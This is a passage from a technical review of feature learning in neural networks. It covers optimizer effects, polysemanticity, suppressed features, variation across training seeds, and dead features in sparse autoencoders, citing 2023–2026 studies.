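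The evidence from larger models is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz trained DeiT-small, an image transformer, on the ImageNet photographs and found that smaller batches gave a lower *effective rank*, a measure of how many directions a network uses substantially. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also scaled the learning rate. Both increases were tiny, though larger than the variation between runs. The runs with larger batches also made fewer updates on the same amount of text, and effective rank does not identify the features involved. Noise does not always restore shared structure. Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches to train a linear network that had to connect several input and output sources, and with simplified Muon the network still memorized each training combination separately.

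### When an optimizer's advantage disappears

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, test whether an optimizer's advantage depends on what else the network can fit. They trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons on 3,124 inputs, most of them irrelevant. In one task, the label is the product of two hidden signs. One of three pairs of signs determines it, and these pairs occur in 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. Accuracy on the rarest pair was as follows:

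| Training condition | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Weights from background noise frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| All irrelevant inputs removed | 89.6% | 90.1% | 87.1% |

Freezing the weights from the background noise at their starting values, so that the network could not adapt to the noise, removed Muon's lead. All three optimizers could then learn the rare pair, although it was no more common than before. A plausible reason, which Zhang and Liu do not establish, is that the network otherwise uses the noise to memorize rare examples, which removes the gradient it needs to learn the rule.

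In a harder task, 20 optimizer configurations all scored between 49.9% and 50.5% on the hardest half of the examples. Freezing the weights from irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to between 68% and 71% for the three main optimizers. Hiding those inputs only after training did not help, so freezing must have affected what the networks learned. But freezing also reduced the number of trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, and Zhang and Liu did not compare it with an equally large reduction elsewhere. In another task with a weaker signal, removing every irrelevant input still left accuracy on the hardest examples near chance.

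No optimizer was consistently resistant to shortcuts. In a task that combined 17 weak pieces of evidence with one strong misleading cue, reversing the cue changed 74% of predictions after training with Muon and 58% after training with Adam. In the task with three pairs, where the cue was less reliable during training, reversing it changed only 7% of predictions with Muon and 10% with Adam. The choice of optimizer can change which feature wins, but which optimizer favors the shortcut more depends on the data.

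### The amount of data

More data can replace the winner. Marty and colleagues model a trained network as a compressed description of its training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the prediction rule, plus the number needed to correct its errors on *N* examples. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with *N*. A complex rule therefore replaces a simple one at about

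N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule)/(bits it saves per example)

If a digit's shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than its color but saves 0.05 more bits per example, the network switches from color to shape at 20,000 examples. A noisier color saves fewer bits, so the network switches after fewer examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training new networks on datasets of different sizes to decide whether a colored handwritten digit was below or above 5. They shuffled one feature at a time to measure how much each network relied on it. Networks trained on more data relied less on color and more on shape. In a second version, the images also contained watermarks that were highly predictive but required the network to memorize many patterns. There, more data shifted the networks from shape to the watermarks, which would fail in a new environment. More data favors features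 that predict better on the training distribution, whether or not they remain reliable elsewhere.

Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of each feature by training networks on it separately, so the predictions were not made from the data alone. Their theory also assumes an abrupt switch between rules that use different features, whereas the real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point. The theory predicts which feature a trained network will rely on for a given *N*, but does not describe how the features compete during a single run.

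### Spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty intended to stop a learned feature from suppressing the others. Called spectral decoupling, it replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. For an example with margin *m*, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

Unlike plain cross-entropy, this loss has a minimum. With λ = 0.01, the minimum is at a margin of about 3.4, so training reduces any larger margin. In the linearized networks that Pezeshki and colleagues analyze, the penalty also removes the interaction between the examples' gradient factors.

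This derivation applies to the lazy regime and does not guarantee that a feature-learning network will use every feature. If one feature alone gives all training examples a margin of 3.4, the gradient is zero and no training signal remains for learning the others. The penalty can help more when the features differ from one example to another.

The original experiments nevertheless found large improvements:

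| Test | Cross-entropy | With spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images altered to cause errors | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, images altered to cause errors | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored digits with the color relation reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA hair color, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

On unaltered CIFAR images, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The test with colored digits gives the best evidence about individual features. On blank colored images, networks trained with and without the spectral decoupling penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the misleading color. The network trained with the penalty was much less confident in its color-based predictions, and when a digit was also present, its shape usually determined the answer. Spectral decoupling therefore reduced color's influence on the network's answers but did not stop the network from learning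 it.

The size of the improvement is less certain. For the colored digits, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test environment, which would not be available in practice. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, they used a modified penalty with four settings tuned separately by class. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, a method that uses labels for the misleading attribute, was more accurate on the worst group (87.8%) and had about the same average accuracy.

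## What selection implies for reading neurons and representations

Spectral decoupling reduced color's influence without removing color from the network, so finding a feature in a network doesn't show how much the network uses it. Researchers who look inside networks can make assumptions that each hold in only some networks. They often assume that a selective neuron represents one feature, and that a neuron representing two features is a sign of too few neurons. They may also assume that a weak or silent feature doesn't matter, or that another training run would have produced the same features.

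### Does a selective neuron stand for one feature?

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data where the useful features are known. Each input has 60 coordinates and belongs to one of 25 clusters, but the network isn't given the cluster labels. In cluster 7, coordinate 7 is close to 1, the other coordinates among the first 25 are close to 0, and the target depends only on coordinate 32. In cluster 8, coordinate 8 is close to 1 and the target depends only on coordinate 33, and the other clusters follow the same pattern. The network therefore has to detect the cluster and then read the one coordinate that matters there.

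The networks had 4,096 hidden neurons. The analysis covered only the active ones, defined as the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the neurons' total importance. A specialization score measures how much of neuron j's incoming weight vector w_j lies along the two directions of a single cluster c, its mean μ_c and its predictive direction v_c:

S_j = max over c of √((w_j · μ_c)² + (w_j · v_c)²) / ‖w_j‖

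Neurons count as specialized if S_j is at least 0.9, which still allows 19% of the squared weight to lie elsewhere. A separate monosemanticity score uses the neuron's activation h_j. If c is the cluster in which the neuron specializes, the score is

M_j = E[h_j² | cluster c] / Σ_r E[h_j² | cluster r]

It equals 1 if the neuron responds only to its own cluster and 0.04 if it responds equally to all 25. The results depended strongly on the activation function:

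| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized (share of active) | Mean M_j of specialized neurons | Specialized neurons with M_j above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% |

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, and the neuron counts as specialized only if both align with the same cluster. Randomly reoriented weights gave almost no specialized neurons, so chance does not explain the scores.

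Comparing only the percentages is misleading because far more neurons stay active in the ReLU network. As a result, it has about 610 specialized neurons, while the GELU network has about 335. ReGLU's mean score of 0.945 covers only its specialized neurons. Combining the columns shows that about 42% of ReGLU's active neurons are specialized and also receive most of their activation from one cluster, compared with 36% for GELU and 10% for ReLU.

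A ReLU neuron can have aligned weights without responding selectively. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 on coordinates 7 and 32 and no bias has a specialization score of 1. But its M_j is only 0.14, because coordinate 32 varies just as much in the other clusters, where it is irrelevant, and activates the neuron there too. If the weight on coordinate 7 is 3 and the bias is −3, the neuron is almost inactive outside cluster 7, and M_j rises to 0.98. A gated neuron can use one of its two weighted sums to detect the cluster and the other to read the value, which may explain ReGLU's high score.

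The scores also change with the data. With 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, the mean M_j for ReLU rose to 0.969, the specialized share for ReGLU rose to 75%, and the specialized share for SwiGLU fell to 40%. A score from one task is therefore weak evidence of how an activation function behaves on another.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that neurons specialize early in training, in a simplified setting. The data are K overlapping Gaussian clusters in 2K dimensions, with two directions per cluster, all perpendicular, and the same cubic curve in every cluster. The network has ReLU neurons without biases and is trained by gradient flow on unlimited data. The output weights start at zero, and the incoming weights start in random directions with a small length ε. For almost every random start, each neuron turns toward the two directions of one cluster. For any tolerance, there is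 a finite time at which all neurons are aligned to within that tolerance, provided ε is small enough.

While the output is tiny, training moves each neuron's weights to increase that neuron's correlation with the target. This correlation is a sum of one term per cluster, and a term is large only if the neuron has weight on both of that cluster's directions. Splitting the weight equally between two clusters roughly halves the best achievable correlation, and neurons that mix clusters are unstable.

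Each neuron's starting direction determines which cluster it selects. The neurons select independently, and each is equally likely to select any cluster, so 196 neurons are enough to cover all 25 clusters with at least 99% probability. The theorem covers only the direction of the weights before the neurons start to influence one another. It does not establish that each neuron responds to only one cluster or stays specialized.

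To check a neuron's selectivity, a researcher has to measure its responses to all kinds of input, because the strongest responses can be misleading. In the example with M_j = 0.14, cluster 7 supplies 63% of all activations above 4 but only 14% of the neuron's total activation energy, so someone who looked only at the top examples would see mostly cluster 7.

Even a truly selective neuron may be unimportant to the network. Nam and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to one output class. Later research showed that these neurons, which once seemed promising for interpretability, are left over from early training. Comparing checkpoints can show when such a neuron became selective, and deleting it tests whether the trained network still depends on it.

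### When two features share a neuron

In a layer with 100 neurons, at most 100 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so if the layer represents 150 features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this arrangement, called *superposition*, can still work when few features are present at once, because a nonlinear decoder can then filter out most of the interference between them. A polysemantic neuron therefore looks like evidence that the network had more features than neurons.

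However, features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance in a network with neurons to spare. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research post by Lecomte and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network that learns to reproduce its input, where each input contains exactly one feature. Every feature i has a list of weights W_i, one per neuron, which the network uses both to encode the feature and to decode it. A penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations favors sparse codes. Ignoring interference between features, and up to constant factors, the size of a nonzero weight w in the list follows

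d|w|/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) · |w| − λ

The first term raises every weight by the same percentage, so on its own it would preserve their ratios. The penalty subtracts the same amount from each weight, which is a larger fraction of a small weight than of a large one. If ‖W_i‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. As the small weights disappear, ‖W_i‖² moves closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one whose weight was largest at the start.

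The same neuron can win for two features. With n features and m neurons, the chance that a given pair has the same initial leader is 1/m, so the expected number of such collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and on average 4,950/1,000, or about 5, start out sharing a neuron. In about half of these pairs, both features have weights of the same sign, so they interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. In the other pairs, the weights have opposite signs. For example, a dog might move the neuron to 1 and an airplane might move it to −1. For a picture of a dog, the decoder then computes −1 for "airplane", which the ReLU on the output changes to the correct value of 0. There is no error, so there is no gradient to separate the two features. The network ends with two or three polysemantic neurons on average, while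 about 900 neurons represent nothing. In the experiments, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula as the width changed.

Adding neurons reduces the two kinds of sharing at different rates. With 100 features, superposition is unnecessary once there are 100 neurons, but the expected number of incidentally polysemantic neurons falls to one only at about 2,500 neurons.

This may happen less often in practice than in the model. The model's inputs never contain two features at once, and a reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on this. If a dog and an airplane appeared together, their contributions would cancel and the network would detect neither. The reader predicted that frequent co-occurrence would remove the polysemanticity. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect needed testing. Penalties on activations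 are also uncommon in ordinary training, although Lecomte et al. later found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can also respond to several features because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons equally, while another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there is no shortage of neurons and the features don't collide. The feature directions are perpendicular, so the sum and difference of the two activations recover the features exactly.

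A researcher can't distinguish these causes from the neuron's responses alone. If the researcher knows the features, comparing their directions can identify a rotation. Training with several seeds helps identify collisions, because the features that share a neuron by chance should differ between seeds. Widening the network should eliminate sharing caused by a shortage, but incidental sharing should fall only in inverse proportion to the width.

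The post also proposes copying a single neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and resuming training. If each copy takes over one of the features, the network did not need to combine them. The researchers suggested this as a remedy but did not report trying it.

### Weak features and suppressed features

A feature missing from a network may have been useful, like the generating feature that the three-feature diagonal network never activated. A feature the network uses can also be easy to overlook, because how strongly it is represented may not match its importance.

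In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output and labels, so learning the easy one did not reduce the residual for the hard one. Gradient starvation therefore can't explain the bias they found in the network's representations.

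*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network that computed both an easy and a hard feature with perfect accuracy on new inputs. The easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

Learning order explains part of the gap, which narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, through different intermediate results, and a measurement based only on the final answer misses much of that activity. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every combination of its four inputs. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

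Methods that focus on the largest sources of variance can therefore miss a feature that the network computes perfectly. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of the hidden layer, accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. A probe, which is a separate predictor trained on the hidden activations, can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. A linear probe read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

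Interventions were more informative. Each one moved the hidden activations along the difference between their averages with and without a feature. For the hard feature, this changed the network's answer on every test example and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. When one feature explains a tenth as much variance as another, its averages are about a third as far apart.

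The bias does not always favor simple or early features, so no fixed correction for complexity would work in every network. ResNets represented an object's shape more strongly than its color, although they learned color first. Some combinations of the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also slightly favored the hard feature.

Unequal representation can also determine which feature a later classifier uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

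A feature can also remain in the hidden layer after it has stopped affecting the output. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied small networks that compress 16 features into four hidden values and then reconstruct them through ReLU outputs. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one hidden axis. After normal training, they kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to stop reconstructing B. They then measured how well the output for B ranked inputs with B above inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance. After suppression, the score was 0.505. Restoring one number, the bias of B's output, to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815.

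The recovery was selective but incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs containing B. A different repair, which took the absolute value of the suppressed signal, also increased the output, but it responded more to A than to B and scored only 0.159. A test that checked only whether the output increased would have counted this repair as a success.

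Much less of B survived when the encoder could also change during suppression. The same ranking scale gives the following comparison for 30 pairs of networks:

| Method of detecting B after suppression | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Network output with the old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe of the hidden values | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision-tree probe of the hidden values | 0.931 | 0.722 |

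The decision-tree probe detected information that the other methods missed, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that a feature is gone. But the remaining signal was fragile, since modest noise in the hidden values reduced the tree's score to chance.

B's encoding could shrink even without a loss on B's own output. When the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, the encoding's length fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, but it stayed at exactly 0.2 when they removed B from the inputs. B was independent of the other features, so its contribution to the shared hidden values only added error to the reconstruction of those features. With the rest of the network fixed, this error is proportional to the square of B's contribution, so gradient flow shrinks that contribution. The gradient from other outputs therefore removes the feature, unlike in gradient starvation, where a feature lacks the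 gradient to grow.

Samanta and colleagues deliberately suppressed B in a very small model. Vasudeva and colleagues found that ordinary training can leave hidden features too, when they refitted the last layer of networks trained on images of digits above photographs. A researcher who suspects a suppressed feature can refit the last layer and try several kinds of probe, using inputs that lack the feature as controls. Earlier checkpoints can show whether the network ever represented the feature more strongly.

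### How far training runs agree

Because the random start helps determine which features a network learns and which neurons represent them, both can differ between training runs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used 100 million tokens of text to compare five language models that differed only in their random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs across the models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that they appeared early, that over 80% stayed universal at later checkpoints, and that deleting them significantly raised the loss.

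Larger models share more neurons with each other, but a smaller fraction of their total. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation. The count grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about four fifths. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. This matching requires no minimum correlation, so the counts are not comparable with the 1% to 5% that Gurnee and colleagues found.

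By several indirect measures, the shared neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others did not. One shared neuron distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09. It is therefore safer to assume that a neuron stands for one feature when it recurs across models.

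Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition between features for limited capacity. The most important features get their own neurons, which makes them recognizable in every model, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between models. Their calculation assumes that the network allocates its capacity optimally. Deriving the pattern from gradient descent is an open problem.

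Attention heads also vary with the seed, mostly in the middle layers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small language model designs. They compared heads by which words they attended to, and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of each of the other copies. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Even unrelated heads would score well above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the method takes the best match, so 0.70 is weaker agreement than it appears.

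Weight decay made the heads more consistent in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads, although the researchers measured it with a different score. Different heads can apparently contribute to similar totals.

Whole algorithms can also differ between seeds. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that networks trained on group composition learned different irreducible representations, and different numbers of them, depending on the seed. The networks often learned larger representations when smaller ones would have been enough, which fits the later finding by He and colleagues that larger representations have an advantage at the start.

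Whether two networks have learned the same solution sometimes depends on the level of description. Earlier research concluded that networks learn entirely different circuits for modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that the architectures it studied all arrange their internal representations on the same class of geometric surfaces. Two networks can therefore use the same method with different frequencies.

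Other differences between seeds are harder to explain away. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), most networks used attention in their second layer to match distant brackets, but one seed reached comparable accuracy with attention in the first. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) compared the effects of an intervention in 25 training settings, with three seeds each. In 13 settings, the share of cases in which the effect had a given sign varied by more than 0.3 between seeds. In eight, the more common sign differed between seeds. Repeating a run with the same seed gave identical results, and in the most variable settings the range across seeds did not narrow with further training.

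Networks with equal accuracy can still differ in their representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small image networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy on handwritten digits, but their representations still differed after 50,000 updates of shared training, according to one similarity measure.

Similarity measures warrant the same caution as other methods that depend on variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard features could look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds good support for the idea that some features and circuits recur across models. The stronger idea, that representations converge on one shared form, has less support and relies largely on measures that recent studies found fragile.

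Training with several random seeds is the obvious way to check whether a mechanism recurs, but a few seeds can miss substantial variation. If 80% of training runs develop a mechanism, there is about a one-in-three chance that five random runs will all contain it. The comparison should also include interventions, because similar activations can have different effects on the output. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to find features, are also trained from a random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures how often their features reappear.

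## Selection among the features of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is also trained by gradient descent, so its features can win, lose or never start to grow. When a researcher uses one to list the features of a language model, a feature may be missing from the list because of the autoencoder's training rather than the model.

### How a dictionary feature dies

The autoencoder reads an activation vector x from a frozen network. Its encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix, adds biases and applies ReLU, which gives one activation h_i per dictionary feature. Its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions d_i, plus a bias b:

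x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimizes the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input x and its reconstruction x̂. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has dimensions, so the autoencoder also needs a way to keep most activations h_i at zero. An L1 autoencoder adds a penalty λ · Σh_i to the loss. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

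Both rules can leave a feature inactive. Suppose x contains a direction of length 1 with strength c, and one dictionary feature with activation h represents it. With half the squared error as the reconstruction loss, the L1 autoencoder minimizes ½(c − h)² + λh, so the best activation is c − λ, or zero if c is below λ. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 has an activation of 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 has an activation of zero.

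Like any ReLU neuron, a feature gets no gradient from inputs that don't activate it. One that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens gets no gradient from about two thirds of batches of 4,096 tokens. A feature that never fires, which researchers call dead, gets no gradient at all, so its encoder weights stop changing.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the part of x that the active features miss. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), this loss cut the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 in a dictionary of 9,216 features for a text-embedding model.

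### Death at initialization

The remedy works much less well for some networks, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the difference to the random start. They split the weighted sum for a feature with encoder weights w into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector, so w · μ is constant across inputs. If it is strongly negative, no input can activate the feature. If it is moderately positive, the feature passes ReLU but may never rank in the top k because other features have a larger constant.

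The severity of feature death depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of features that start out permanently off under ReLU is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. Under a top-k rule that keeps 64 of 8,192 features, the corresponding formula gives 98% at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with feature death under ReLU and 0.89 with feature death under the top-k rule.

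Training can revive features that lost the top-k comparison, because the winners' activations shrink and free some places in the top k. Features with permanently negative sums can recover only as the autoencoder's bias approaches μ, which is slow when μ is large. In simulations with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss can't revive these features directly, because it also applies ReLU.

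Subtracting μ from the start removes the problem in most models. In the protein model AlphaFold3, it lowered the share of dead features at initialization from 98% to under 5%. For ESM3, another protein model, a centered dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered dictionary of 8,192 captured 73. Centering was not enough for the genomic model Evo1, where four of 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance and few features can reach the top k.

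### Starvation as geometric instability

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a different explanation, based on overlap between dictionary directions. For a fixed dictionary, the ideal L1 code solves a Lasso problem, which normally requires an iterative algorithm. The encoder has to approximate that code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

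The ideal code becomes harder for an encoder to approximate as feature directions overlap more. If two active directions have correlation ρ, a small change in x can change the ideal code by up to 1/√(1 − ρ) times as much, which is 10 times at ρ = 0.99 and 100 times at ρ = 0.9999. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that an encoder with moderate weights can't follow such steep changes, so training pushes the unstable features below the ReLU threshold, where they die. They prove results about this steepness, but not that it causes features to die.

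Their remedy borrows the adaptive elastic net from statistics:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ · Σw_i h_i + λ₂ · Σh_i²

The squared penalty limits the steepness to 1/(2√(2λ₂)), however much the directions overlap. With the value used for the largest model, λ₂ = 0.0001, this limit is still about 35. The weights w_i depend on a running average of each feature's activation, so that the L1 penalty is lighter for active features than for inactive ones.

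These weights also create a rich-get-richer effect. A feature with weak activations early in training gets a growing penalty that can eliminate it, so Chaudhry and colleagues keep all weights equal during a warm-up period. They attribute the more even use of features to heavier penalties on very active ones, but their formula for w_i penalizes those features less. The squared penalty is a more likely cause, because it penalizes one large activation more than several small ones. Adaptive weights without the squared penalty often made the dictionary collapse.

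Under three assumptions, a theorem guarantees that the method selects exactly the true features and removes the L1 shrinkage:

- Every true feature has an average activation above some fixed positive level.
- The running averages converge to the averages of an ideal code that already uses only the true features.
- The L1 penalty vanishes for true features and grows without limit for all others.

The second assumption rules out the failure the method is meant to prevent, because a true feature that has died has a running average of zero. The theorem also applies to exact solutions for a given dictionary, not to a trained encoder, and in practice the weights stay between 0.01 and 10.

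The experiments show fewer dead features in most settings, usually at a cost in explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

| Activations | Active features per input, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, strongly overlapping | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
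| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

None of these autoencoders used the auxiliary loss, so the comparison makes TopK look worse than it is in normal use. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with that loss on the same layer of Pythia 70M. Only 1.4% of their features were dead at k = 128, even though their dictionary was twice as large. But at k = 256, 69% of the features were dead.

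### The feature lottery

Features that stay alive can still differ in how interpretable they become. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) asks how early in training one can tell which will become more interpretable.

The theory starts from a probe that describes a network's activations as several round clusters of equal width. If the assumed width is larger than the spread of the data, the best position for every cluster center is the overall average. Once the width falls below the spread in the data's widest direction, this arrangement becomes unstable and the centers move apart. With precision β defined as one over the squared width, the critical value is

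β_c = 1/(largest variance of the activations in any direction)

Just past this point, the separation ε follows

dε/dt = (β − β_c) · ε − αε³ + noise

The first term amplifies small differences, and the cubic term stops their growth. A change from one stable state to several is called a bifurcation. At this bifurcation, all the centers become free to move at the same time, and small early differences help determine where each one goes. Yang calls the corresponding event in a sparse autoencoder a feature lottery.

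Yang proves that, in simplified equations for cluster centers with weak interactions and limited noise, each center's direction stays positively correlated with its early direction for a finite time. No derivation shows that dictionary features obey these equations, so the experiments test whether early differences persist, not whether this mechanism causes them to persist.

The main experiment used layer 6 of Pythia 160M and a dictionary of 2,048 features, with 64 active per token. Yang measured each feature's *purity*, the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that have the same part of speech. Early purity predicted final purity as follows:

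| Training step | Share of training | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

The tenth of features with the highest purity at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82 over three seeds, and the lowest tenth finished at 0.47, compared with a chance level of 0.22. The correlation between early and final purity remained between 0.37 and 0.51 when Yang compared only features that respond to similarly common words, so word frequency doesn't explain it. The correlation was also positive for dictionaries from 256 to 8,192 features, and L1 autoencoders showed a similar pattern.

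A feature's final interpretability is only partly predictable after 5% of training. A rank correlation of 0.41 accounts for about a sixth of the variation in final ranks, and much of the ordering emerges later. Purity measures only one kind of interpretability. A feature that switches from responding to nouns to responding to verbs can keep a high score, while a feature for names of rivers may score no higher than one for nouns in general. The study does not test whether successful features hinder others, which would require removing some of the successful ones during training.

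### Setting how often features fire

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prevent starvation by directly controlling how often each dictionary neuron fires. Their method, bias adaptation, uses gradient descent to train the weights but not the neurons' biases. Instead, at regular intervals, it lowers the bias of any neuron that fires more often than its target rate and raises the bias of any neuron that almost never fires, so a silent neuron becomes active again without needing a gradient.

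A neuron's target firing rate should be close to the frequency of the feature it is meant to learn. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of inputs. If the neuron fires on 10% of inputs, at least 90% of the inputs that train it lack the feature and pull its weights in other directions. If it fires on 0.01%, it learns from at most 1% of the feature's examples.

For data with many features per input, the theory gives the workable range of firing rates p for a feature of frequency f in d dimensions, up to constants and logarithms:

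f ≤ p ≤ the smaller of √f and d · f

For a feature that occurs in 0.01% of inputs, the allowed rates range from 0.01% to 1% in 1,000 dimensions, but only up to 0.5% in 50 dimensions. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, so the neuron has to be more selective. The range also narrowed in simulations.

The recovery theorem states that, with high probability, at least one neuron aligns almost perfectly with each true feature after a constant number of steps. Its simplest form assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and that every input is the sum of exactly s of them, chosen uniformly and equally weighted. All features are then equally common, so a single target rate is enough.

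The number of neurons must grow at least as fast as n · p^(−s), where n is the number of features. With s = 3 and p = 1%, that would be about a million neurons per feature, ignoring constants. The simulations needed far fewer, with 512 neurons for 128 features in one case. The theorem guarantees that every feature has a neuron, but not that every neuron represents a single feature.

Features in real text occur at very different frequencies, so the practical version divides the neurons into groups with target rates from about 50% down to 0.1% or less. On synthetic data where inputs contained either 3 or 20 features, this grouped method recovered all 128 features. TopK recovered 98% at k = 20 but 23% at k = 50. The grouped method also depends on its settings, since it recovered 4% when the target rates didn't cover the right range.

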